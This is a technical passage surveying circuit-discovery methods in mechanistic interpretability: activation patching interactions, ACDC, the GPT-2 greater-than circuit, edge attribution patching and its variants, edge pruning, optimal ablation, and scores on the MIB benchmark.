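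Some standard tests of circuit-finding methods hardly involve this problem. They use Tracr, which compiles ordinary programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the right circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 compiled models, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and pair of inputs. A method can therefore do well on these tests and still fail on a trained model.

### Why neither ranking is enough

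The table shows the effects of five heads on the logit difference when the corrupted prompts use three unrelated names.

| Head | Class | Denoising effect | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.6 | −2.3 | 0.3 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.1 | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.6 | 0.4 | −1.2 |

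Noising understates the effect of the Name Mover heads. Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, because corrupting it alone raises the logit difference. Path patching, which prevents the other heads from compensating, had shown a strong direct effect for the same head. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Mover heads rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

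Subtracting the interaction and ranking heads by the denoising effect alone misses a different part of the circuit. Ranking by the noising effect puts all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads in the top 26, the size of the published circuit, while ranking by the denoising effect leaves out eight of them. These heads only help to signal which name to avoid, and in a corrupted prompt that contains neither "Mary" nor "John", that signal can't make a Name Mover head copy "Mary". Restoring a Name Mover head has a much larger effect because its stored output already contains "Mary".

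Exchanging the two names makes the prompts more similar and brings the rankings into agreement, but it also hides the Induction heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and treating it as information about what a head does.

### Removing heads in groups

Components can also interact when the experimenter changes them together. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with those from three-name prompts, the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they replaced only the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads, it fell by 4.75. Replacing all the heads caused the smaller drop in 860 of their 1,000 pairs of prompts.

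The explanation is that the other 118 heads have opposite effects in the two situations. While the circuit is intact, removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so on balance they help. Once the circuit is gone, removing them raises it by about 1.08, so they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The difference between these effects, −2.52, is the interaction between the two groups:

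4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

(The small discrepancy comes from rounding.) Adding up the separate effects would have predicted a fall of 6.19.

The same calculation shows which heads respond to the loss of the Name Mover heads. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble them (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) have about the same effect whether or not the Name Mover heads are present, so they look more like extra, weaker Name Mover heads than backups. Head 10.2 is closer to a true backup, because its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Mover heads are removed. The same removal changes head 11.2 from harming the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

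Head 10.7 changes even more. Its noising effect goes from −1.25 to +0.27, a shift of about 1.5, while the shifts of all eight backup heads add up to about 1.1. Such shifts don't necessarily combine by addition, but the comparison supports the view that much of the apparent takeover comes from one head no longer opposing the answer.

A head's overall interaction score can't show any of this. All four name-mover-like backup heads have negative scores, but only one contributes noticeably more when the Name Mover heads are removed, so a negative score doesn't show that a head can replace them. To find out which heads depend on each other, the experimenter has to change them together.

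### Joint patching

Kadu and colleagues examine what patching one component at a time cannot determine. Suppose head A feeds head B, and B always outputs twice what A does. Normally A outputs 1 and B outputs 2. Writing A and B for the heads' outputs, one imaginary network outputs A + B, and another outputs A + B + (A − 1)(B − 2A).

| Experiment | A | B | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
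| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A and let B recompute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A and hold B at its normal value | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Patch both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three experiments give the same results in both networks, because the extra term is zero whenever A is normal or B follows from A. But lowering B from 2 to 1 always lowers the first network's score by 1 point, while in the second network it lowers the score by 1 point when A is normal and has no effect once A has changed. A researcher who measured B's effect with a single patch would be wrong to assume that it stays the same after A changes.

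Joint patching sets both heads' outputs at once and so provides the missing results. Kadu and colleagues combine four of the runs:

contrast = Y(both patched) − Y(A patched, B held) − Y(B patched) + Y(neither patched)

This is 1 − 2 − 2 + 3 = 0 for the first network and 0 − 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 for the second. It has the same form as INT, but it measures B's interaction with one chosen head instead of with everything else that changing the prompt affects.

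This contrast gives the earlier result that changing an S-Inhibition head (A) alters the effect of a Name Mover head (B) by only 2.62% of its usual size. That figure is the median of 31 runs over three prompts in GPT-2 Small. Each run's figure is a root-mean-square average over 256 combinations of outputs. In a typical run, the largest deviation for a single combination was 17.4%.

A replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria registered in advance, also found small contrasts in all eight sentence templates. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory. They had planned to compare these pairs with control pairs, in which A was an early head with no known role in the task, but most control contrasts were too close to the computer's rounding error to measure reliably.

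This result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for the Name Mover heads. They changed every name in the prompt, which alters activations throughout the network, while Kadu and colleagues kept the prompt and changed one other head. A smaller change to the rest of the network should usually produce a smaller interaction. The studies suggest that single-head effects can be a good guide for some pairs of heads and small changes, but researchers have to check each case.

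Fitting a formula to single-patch results is a poor substitute for that check. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to theirs and used it to predict the contrasts. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

Each contrast needs only two runs beyond those from ordinary patching. Choosing which heads to patch together is harder, because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of heads. Wang and colleagues already knew that three heads did the same job, so they removed all three at once and found the backup heads.

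## Comparing years: automatic search edge by edge

In path patching, a person decides after each round which components and routes to test next. Conmy and colleagues automated these decisions with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which tests every edge in the network's graph. One of their test cases was comparing years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 32. Other researchers had already traced a circuit for this task by hand, so Conmy and colleagues could compare ACDC's result with it.

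### The circuit found by hand

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, built their prompts from this one sentence, with 120 different nouns in place of "war" and start years from the 12th to the 18th century. They used only years that GPT-2 Small reads as two tokens, such as "17" and "32", so the answer is always a two-digit ending. Many endings are correct, so they compared two groups of answers instead of two single tokens. For a start year ending in 32, the measure is

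probability difference = total probability of endings above 32 − total probability of endings up to 32

GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7%, where 100% would mean that it gave all its probability to correct endings.

In the corrupted prompts, the start year ends in 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17", so almost any ending for the second year is correct. A component that receives this prompt has no information about the 32, and it may favour endings that are too low for the original sentence.

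Path patching showed that MLP blocks 8 to 11 at the last token have the strongest direct effects on the logits. Attention heads must supply these blocks with the start year from its earlier position. Hanna and colleagues traced the blocks' inputs back to several heads in layers 5 to 9. These heads attend to the "32" and copy it to the last token, where their output raises the logit of "32". MLP blocks 9 and 10 then raise the logits of endings above 32, and block 11 mainly raises those for roughly the first 50 years after it.

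To test the circuit, they gave the original prompt only to the routes inside it and the 01 prompt to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they did the reverse, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to end years before the war's start year than to years after it.

### The ACDC algorithm

The user of ACDC supplies a graph, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

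1. Start with the full graph and sort its nodes from output to input.
2. At the current node, choose one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges deleted earlier also carry corrupted values.
3. Run the network on the clean prompts and measure the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the full network's.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
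5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

If G is the full network, H the current subgraph and H′ the same subgraph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge when

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

Each test is a noising experiment on a single edge, but earlier deletions have already altered the network around it. The threshold limits only the increase at each step, so thousands of deletions that each pass the test can add up to a large change.

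### An example with five edges

In an invented network, heads A and B both read the input and write to the output, and a fifth edge runs directly from the input to the output. On the clean prompt, A outputs 1, B outputs 0.8 and the direct edge carries 0.3. On the corrupted prompt all three values are 0. The network computes

output = max(A, B) + direct edge

which is 1.3 on the clean prompt. To keep the arithmetic simple, the distance from the full network is 1.3 minus the current output, in place of the KL divergence. With a threshold of 0.25, and A tested before B, the search goes as follows:

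| Edge tested | Output without it | Distance before | Distance after | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → output | 1.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Delete |
| B → output | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Keep |
| Input → output | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Keep |
| Input → A | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Delete |
| Input → B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Keep |

The search keeps B and deletes A, although A has the larger output. If it tests B first, it deletes B at no cost and keeps A. Other thresholds give other circuits:

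| Threshold | A tested first | B tested first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A and direct edge (distance 0) | A and direct edge (distance 0) |
| 0.25 | B and direct edge (distance 0.2) | A and direct edge (distance 0) |
| 0.5 | B only (distance 0.5) | A only (distance 0.3) |

At a threshold of 0.1, deleting A changes the output too much in either order, so both searches keep A and delete B. Neither search keeps both heads at any positive threshold, because deleting B never changes the output while A is present.

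Real searches are sensitive to the order too. By default, ACDC tests later layers first and, within each layer, higher-numbered heads first. On a task that involves copying sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better results by reversing the order of the heads. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so nothing about a task favours one order. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, varied the order of heads within layers on the task with "Mary" and "John", keeping the threshold fixed. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one.

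*LAWFUL* (2026) uses a different greedy search, which tries eight random deletion orders and returns the smallest circuit it finds. The result therefore depends less on any one order. The search would still drop A or B in the example, since a circuit with both is larger.

The threshold is equally hard to justify when a task has no reference circuit. For such a task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes running ACDC at many thresholds and looking for circuits that no other circuit beat on both size and KL divergence. A person then chose among these circuits.

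### What ACDC recovered

In the run that Conmy and colleagues highlight, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges on the year task. All 68 belonged to the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. This run used the probability difference instead of the KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585.

To score such results, Conmy and colleagues listed the 262 edges of the circuit found by hand and treated the search as a classification problem. The true-positive rate is the share of listed edges that the search keeps, here 68 / 262 = 26%. The false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps, here 0. Lower thresholds generally keep more edges of both kinds. The method's overall score is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over many thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing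 would give about 0.5.

| Measure used in the search | Value on deleted edges | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | From corrupted prompt | 0.853 |
| Probability difference | From corrupted prompt | 0.461 |
| KL divergence | Zero | 0.701 |
| Probability difference | Zero | 0.491 |

The 68-edge circuit therefore came from the setting with the lowest area. The two results are compatible because the area covers all thresholds, and Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between tested thresholds pessimistically. But a search that is accurate at one well-chosen threshold is of limited help to someone who has no answer key for choosing that threshold.

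The best setting also varied with the task. On two small models compiled with Tracr, ACDC recovered the known circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but the areas were only 0.68 and 0.20 when it used corrupted activations instead.

The area can also be high when many of the returned edges are wrong, because nearly all edges lie outside the hand-found circuit. Suppose a search returns 400 edges, of which 200 are in the hand-found circuit. It has found 76% of that circuit's edges with a false-positive rate of only 0.6%, yet half of the edges it returned are wrong by that standard.

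### Cost

Each test requires at least one more forward pass, so searching GPT-2 Small at a single threshold takes tens of thousands of passes. Because the graph is so dense, doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of edges.

A coarse graph makes the search faster. Conmy and colleagues' finer graphs gave each head separate query, key and value inputs. Without that split, one run on the "Mary" and "John" task took eight minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Larger runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The software caused part of this slowness. Miller and colleagues wrote a much faster version whose running time doesn't depend on how many edges the circuit keeps.

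The number of tests remains the main obstacle for larger models. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours on an A100 to find a circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large. Methods that use gradients to estimate every edge's effect at once took less than ten seconds.

### Redundant and opposing components

Conmy and colleagues confirmed the problem with redundant routes in a tiny transformer built for the purpose. Two heads fed an MLP block that needed only one of them, and ACDC deleted the first head it tested and kept the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a denoising test for every edge. Denoising would detect both heads in the five-edge example, as in the earlier max(a, b) network. But denoising alone could drop one of two components that work only together.

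They tested the combination on three tasks in GPT-2 Small, including the comparison of years. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of equal size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuit missed fewer alternative routes. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful when run on their own, so measuring faithfulness did not reveal the missing routes.

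ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. If the search uses the probability difference or logit difference, deleting such a component raises the score, so ACDC accepts the deletion at any positive threshold. The resulting circuit can then score higher than the full model. Some searches on the "Mary" and "John" task produced circuits with logit differences above 15, while the full model's was about 4.

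KL divergence penalises changes in both directions, which is one reason Conmy and colleagues prefer it, but the search can still miss components that oppose the right answer. If earlier deletions have weakened that answer, deleting an opposing component can bring the output closer to the full network's. With a threshold of 0.0575, the search on "Mary" and "John" kept nine heads, all from the published circuit, but missed both Negative Name Mover heads. With a threshold of 0.00398, it found the negative heads, but also many heads outside the published circuit.

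Greedy deletion can also keep components that a circuit doesn't need. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which two components cancel each other. Removing either one changes the answer, but removing both does not, so a search that tests them separately keeps both. The paper also proves that a single greedy pass does not, in general, guarantee much about the circuit's size. Repeating the pass until no single component can be deleted gives a stronger guarantee, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the graph's size. For 32,000 edges that is about a billion tests, and the circuit could still contain a cancelling pair.

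A single pass would rule out such pairs if adding components to a faithful circuit could never make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues designed tests with this property and applied them to small image classifiers. The usual tests for language models don't have it, because adding a Negative Name Mover head to a circuit that matches the model can make the match worse.

### The hand-found circuit as an answer key

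Scoring ACDC by its overlap with a hand-found circuit assumes that the hand-found circuit is correct. Conmy and colleagues doubt that assumption because researchers who trace circuits often report gaps in their understanding and may include unnecessary edges or miss important ones.

Conmy and colleagues also made decisions of their own when they compiled the list of 262 edges. Hanna and colleagues' original circuit let all earlier layers feed the queries of the heads that read the start year. These connections would have made up more than half of the list, so Conmy and colleagues included only those from early MLP blocks, a choice that affected every score.

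Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested the year circuit directly. It failed all three of their strict tests:

- The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better on a random prompt.
- With the circuit removed, the rest of the network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Every edge in the circuit should matter more than edges added at random.

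About half of the circuit's edges could be removed without reducing its faithfulness. The circuit is still far from arbitrary, because it was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

If half of the listed edges are unnecessary, a search that correctly left them all out would find at most 50% of the list. ACDC's 26% may therefore result partly from missing important edges and partly from correctly leaving out unnecessary ones, and the score can't separate the two. Agreement between the two searches is also weaker evidence because Hanna and colleagues found their circuit by noising with the same kind of corrupted prompt, so both searches may have missed the same redundant routes.

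Andersen and colleagues found a similar problem on a task of completing a Python function's documentation. Pruning produced a circuit that omitted some heads in their reference circuit but performed the task better. They conclude that overlap alone is an inadequate score and that the reference may be only one of several good circuits.

One alternative is to check whether a search finds circuits where there are none. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights of trained networks, which destroys the behaviour but preserves many general properties of the activations. They then used each method to search for a subgraph that reproduced the original network's output. ACDC had little success, as it should, but two older pruning methods did better in some settings, which suggests that they can report circuits that don't exist.

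Another option is to build networks whose circuits are known in advance. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to implement specified circuits. On these, ACDC identified the true circuits much better than an older pruning method and about as well as a gradient-based method. These reference circuits are more trustworthy, but each model performs only one simple algorithm, whereas GPT-2 Small compares years using components that also serve many other tasks.

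## Gradient estimates and learned masks compared on one benchmark

ACDC tests one edge at a time, which takes too long in large networks. Gradient methods instead estimate every edge's effect from a few runs of the network. Mask methods attach an adjustable number to each edge and train these numbers together until only a small circuit remains. In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares such methods on the same tasks and models.

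### Edge attribution patching

A gradient is a slope. It gives the rate at which an output measure, such as the logit difference, changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. Networks learn by following gradients, so standard software can already compute the slopes for all internal numbers in a single backward pass. Neel Nanda proposed using them to predict the result of a patch without carrying it out, which he called attribution patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges, as edge attribution patching (EAP):

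1. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the outputs again.
3. Run one backward pass from the clean output to get the gradient at each component's input.
4. Score every edge with the formula below, average the scores over many pairs of prompts, and keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

estimated effect = (sender's corrupted activation − its clean activation) × gradient at the receiver's input

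If the sender outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the slope at the receiver is 0.5, the estimate is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. Real activations are lists of numbers, so the method multiplies entry by entry and adds the results. Each pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the network has.

Syed and colleagues scored EAP by its overlap with circuits found by hand. EAP did better than ACDC on two of three tasks, although its estimates of patching effects were poor. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, the R² between the estimates and the effects of real patches was only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. The estimates were about twice as large as the real effects.

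A metric as simple as min(z, 1), where z is the value an edge carries, can produce estimates that are too small as well as ones that are too large. This metric rises with z until z reaches 1, then stays flat.

| Clean z | Corrupted z | True change in the metric | Slope at clean z | EAP's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | +1 | 1 | +2 |

In the first row, the edge matters, but EAP estimates zero effect because the metric is flat at the clean value. In the second row, EAP extends the initial slope all the way to 2, so its estimate is twice the true effect. Syed and colleagues saw curves like the second when they gradually moved the most overestimated edges from their clean to their corrupted values.

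The same problem rules out KL divergence as the metric. The divergence between the patched and clean outputs is 0 when nothing is patched, and it can't be negative. It is therefore at its minimum on the clean run, where its gradient is 0, so every edge gets a score of 0.

### Averaging the slope

One solution is to average the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted values. In the first row of the table, the slope is 1 at z = 0.25 and 0.75, and 0 at z = 1.25 and 1.75. The average is 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1, equal to the true change. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced a method based on this idea, called EAP-IG. "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter.

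EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in different proportions, runs the network on each blend and averages the gradients. This is faster than moving each edge separately, which would be as slow as patching. Five blends were enough, so EAP-IG takes roughly five times as long as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, since the output on a blend differs from the clean output.

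Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with real patching of every edge on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. When the task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. This was partly because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the task depends on. EAP-IG didn't underestimate this edge. When the model had to name a country from its capital, EAP-IG's circuits beat EAP's by at least 0.2 in faithfulness at every size, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. But on the task with "Mary" and "John", circuits from both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8.

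EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the real effects than EAP's did, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, and they identified more of the few dozen most important edges. Surprisingly, they weren't consistently closer to the real effects. The errors may have remained large because blending changes the whole prompt at once. The average slope therefore doesn't describe a patch to one edge in an otherwise clean run, although it did describe the patch in the min(z, 1) example.

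The same experiments also suggest that overlap is a bad way to score circuits. The circuit for naming countries and a circuit for naming categories (such as "gems" for diamonds) shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Two circuits can thus share many components but differ in whether they contain the few that a task requires.

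### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for important nodes that attribution patching misses, and found two common causes.

The first place where gradient estimates can fail is attention. A head turns its match scores into attention weights with a softmax, which is nearly flat when one position already has almost all the attention. Suppose a position's score relative to the others is 6 on the clean prompt, giving an attention weight of 0.998, and corrupting its key lowers the score to −2, giving a weight of 0.12. The weight falls by 0.88, but the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. For all keys and queries together, this adds less computation than two forward passes.

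The second cause is cancellation. If a node raises the metric by 5.0 directly but lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, its total effect is 0.5. Overestimating the 4.5 by 10%, as 4.95, reduces the estimated total to 0.05, a tenth of the true value. The remedy is to repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates. When the pass blocks the layer that carries the −4.5, the estimate is 5.0, so the node no longer looks unimportant.

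AtP\*, the method with both corrections, is meant as a first filter. Experimenters then actually patch the highest-ranked nodes to remove false alarms, and patch random groups of the remaining nodes to estimate how large an effect the filter could have missed. Large models need such a filter because each combination of neuron and position would otherwise need its own forward pass, and DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion of these combinations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

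Relevance patching, the method in *RelP* (2025), replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique divides the output score among the components of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats the process layer by layer. The total stays the same at every layer, so a locally flat slope doesn't make a component's share vanish as it can with a gradient.

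### Learned masks

All these methods score edges separately, although an edge's effect can depend on which others remain. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead train a choice of edges as a whole. Each edge gets a mask z between 0 and 1, and the receiver takes in

z × clean activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation

from that edge. The network's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the masks, to keep the KL divergence from the full network low while a penalty pushes the number of edges down to a target.

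In a hypothetical example, edge A adds 3 to the output and edge B adds 0.2. Both carry 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the penalty is 0.5 times the sum of the two masks. Lowering B's mask from 1 to 0 changes the output by only 0.2 and reduces the penalty by 0.5, so training removes B. Lowering A's mask to 0 would reduce the penalty by the same amount but change the output by 3, so training keeps A.

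Edge Pruning rounds every mask to 0 or 1 at the end. Rounding could change the result, because a mask of 0.5 passes on a mixture that no real circuit would contain. The method therefore adds randomness during training that makes masks of exactly 0 or 1 common.

The table compares three methods on the "Mary" and "John" task in GPT-2 Small. Each circuit keeps about 3.4% of the edges, and lower divergence is better.

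| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning has an advantage here because it trains on KL divergence, the measure the table reports, and EAP can't use that measure. But its circuits also had the best task performance on all four language tasks that Bhaskar and colleagues tried. With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning was even faster than EAP because it kept the same number of training steps and used most prompts only once.

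They also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False", either after an instruction or after three worked examples. The instruction circuit had 1,041 edges and an accuracy of 79%, against 82% for the full model. The circuit and the full model disagreed on 10% of the prompts, even though their accuracies differed by only three points. The circuit for worked examples had 1,464 edges and shared 653 of them with the instruction circuit. With only those 653 edges, the model answered 72.5% of the instruction prompts correctly, which suggests that it uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

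The method needs a lot of memory. Each receiver may take a different mixture of the earlier components' outputs, so the software has to store every output separately instead of keeping one running sum. Applying the method to CodeLlama-13B required 32 H100 graphics processors. Masks don't solve the problem of redundancy either. If a network outputs max(a, b), dropping the smaller value reduces the penalty without changing the output.

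### Learned replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use training to choose the value that replaces an ablated component. They point out that ablation can do damage both by deleting the information the component carried and by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the network needs the component.

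Suppose a head outputs 3 on three quarters of inputs and 11 on the rest, and a later component switches on when it receives more than 4. The head's mean output is 5, so mean ablation switches the later component on for every input, which is wrong three quarters of the time. Replacing the output with 3 keeps the component off, which is wrong only a quarter of the time. No constant can do better, because it is the same for both kinds of input. The errors on that quarter of inputs are due to deletion, and the additional half under mean ablation is due to spoofing.

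Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that brings the ablated network's output closest to the full network's, on average over the task's prompts. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 Small, on the task with "Mary" and "John", optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as setting the output to zero. Most of the damage from those three methods was therefore spoofing. Optimal ablation did 89% as much damage as substituting activations from a matched prompt with different names, so a well-chosen corrupted prompt avoids most of the problem.

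They also used the method for causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a learned constant instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 43% of the lost probability, compared with 20% when noise was used. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which probably matter little at that token, the average recovery fell from 7% with noise to less than 2% with the constant. Both versions pointed to the same important layers, but these stood out more clearly with the constant.

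Li and Janson combine learned constants (optimal ablation) with masks of their own design. Hand-found circuits look much better under this test. With the usual replacements, a search can find circuits that are no larger than the hand-found one for "Mary" and "John" and diverge about 85% less from the model. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of that size diverges only 29% less. Li and Janson take this as a sign that earlier tests were too harsh, but that conclusion depends on the hand-found circuit being nearly right. The constants are also trained to make the circuit reproduce the model. They can't carry information about a particular prompt, but they can supply whatever all the prompts have in common, so the test may miss components the task needs.

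### The benchmark's tasks and measures

MIB's circuit track covers four kinds of task: completing the "Mary" and "John" sentences, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and answering school science questions, split into an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The track includes only model-task pairs in which the model is at least 75% accurate.

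For each pair, a method submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. The evaluation gives everything outside the circuit its activation from a matched prompt with a different answer, then computes

faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference − empty circuit's) / (full model's − empty circuit's)

A faithfulness of 1 matches the full model, and a value above 1 means the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the model does. The benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size and reports two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

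CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose two methods are tested at three circuit sizes, weighted equally. A method with faithfulness 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0 has a CPR of 1.0 and a CMD of 0.33. Another with 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 has a slightly lower CPR, 0.97, but a much better CMD, 0.03. CPR rewards circuits that leave out components working against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Mover heads. CMD penalises this omission, so it is the better guide for explaining what the model does.

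Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, because the interval from 20% to 50% of the network is wider than all the intervals below it combined. So a method can have an excellent CMD even if its circuits at 1%, which are much easier for a person to study, are poor.

### Scores

When the benchmark came out, gradient attribution and learned masks did better than other approaches to finding circuits. In November 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues) reported the results of an open competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods, which the organisers scored on hidden test prompts. Each cell below gives the CMD and then the CPR.

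| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 0.82 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.22 / 0.98 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.37 / 0.63 |
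| Edge Pruning, starting from EAP-IG | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 | – | – |
| Average of all four | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 | – | – |
| EAP-IG with filtered edges | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 | 0.45 / 1.22 | – |

Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7, so all these methods did better than chance. The two scores in a cell can't always come from the same circuits, though. Circuits with a CPR of 1.85 would have an average distance from 1 of at least 0.85, but the reported CMD is 0.03. A method can reach both scores by choosing edges differently for each, for instance by taking only edges that help the right answer for CPR and the edges with the largest effects of either sign for CMD.

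Averaging the slope lowered CMD from 0.15 to 0.02 for names in Qwen. It made no difference for names in GPT-2, and plain EAP was closer to the model on the two Llama tasks in the table. Flat gradients therefore seem to be a serious problem only in some cases.

Learned masks did less well here than in the comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues. When Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG's scores, it barely changed CMD and raised CPR in two of three cases. The different measures may partly explain this, since CMD is based on only two answers and gives most weight to large circuits, while KL divergence covers every possible next token. The fifth row comes from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, in which Mondorf, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of the four methods above it. This average had the best CPR in all three cases where they entered it.

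The last row shows the method of Nikankin and colleagues, who dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. They also controlled the share of edges that help the right answer, and replaced greedy selection with an exact optimisation. Their method had some of the lowest CMDs in the competition, but its CMD on multiple choice in Llama was 0.45, five times EAP's. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly the best.

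Patching every edge wasn't always better than estimating the result. On the names task, patching had a CPR of 2.30 in GPT-2, higher than EAP-IG's 1.85, but in Qwen its CPR was 1.21, lower than EAP-IG's 1.63. Exact scores for single edges don't account for how edges interact, so more accurate estimates don't guarantee a better circuit. The best unit to score also varied. Methods that scored whole nodes did badly on most tasks, but one of them had the highest CPR for multiple choice in Llama, 1.87.

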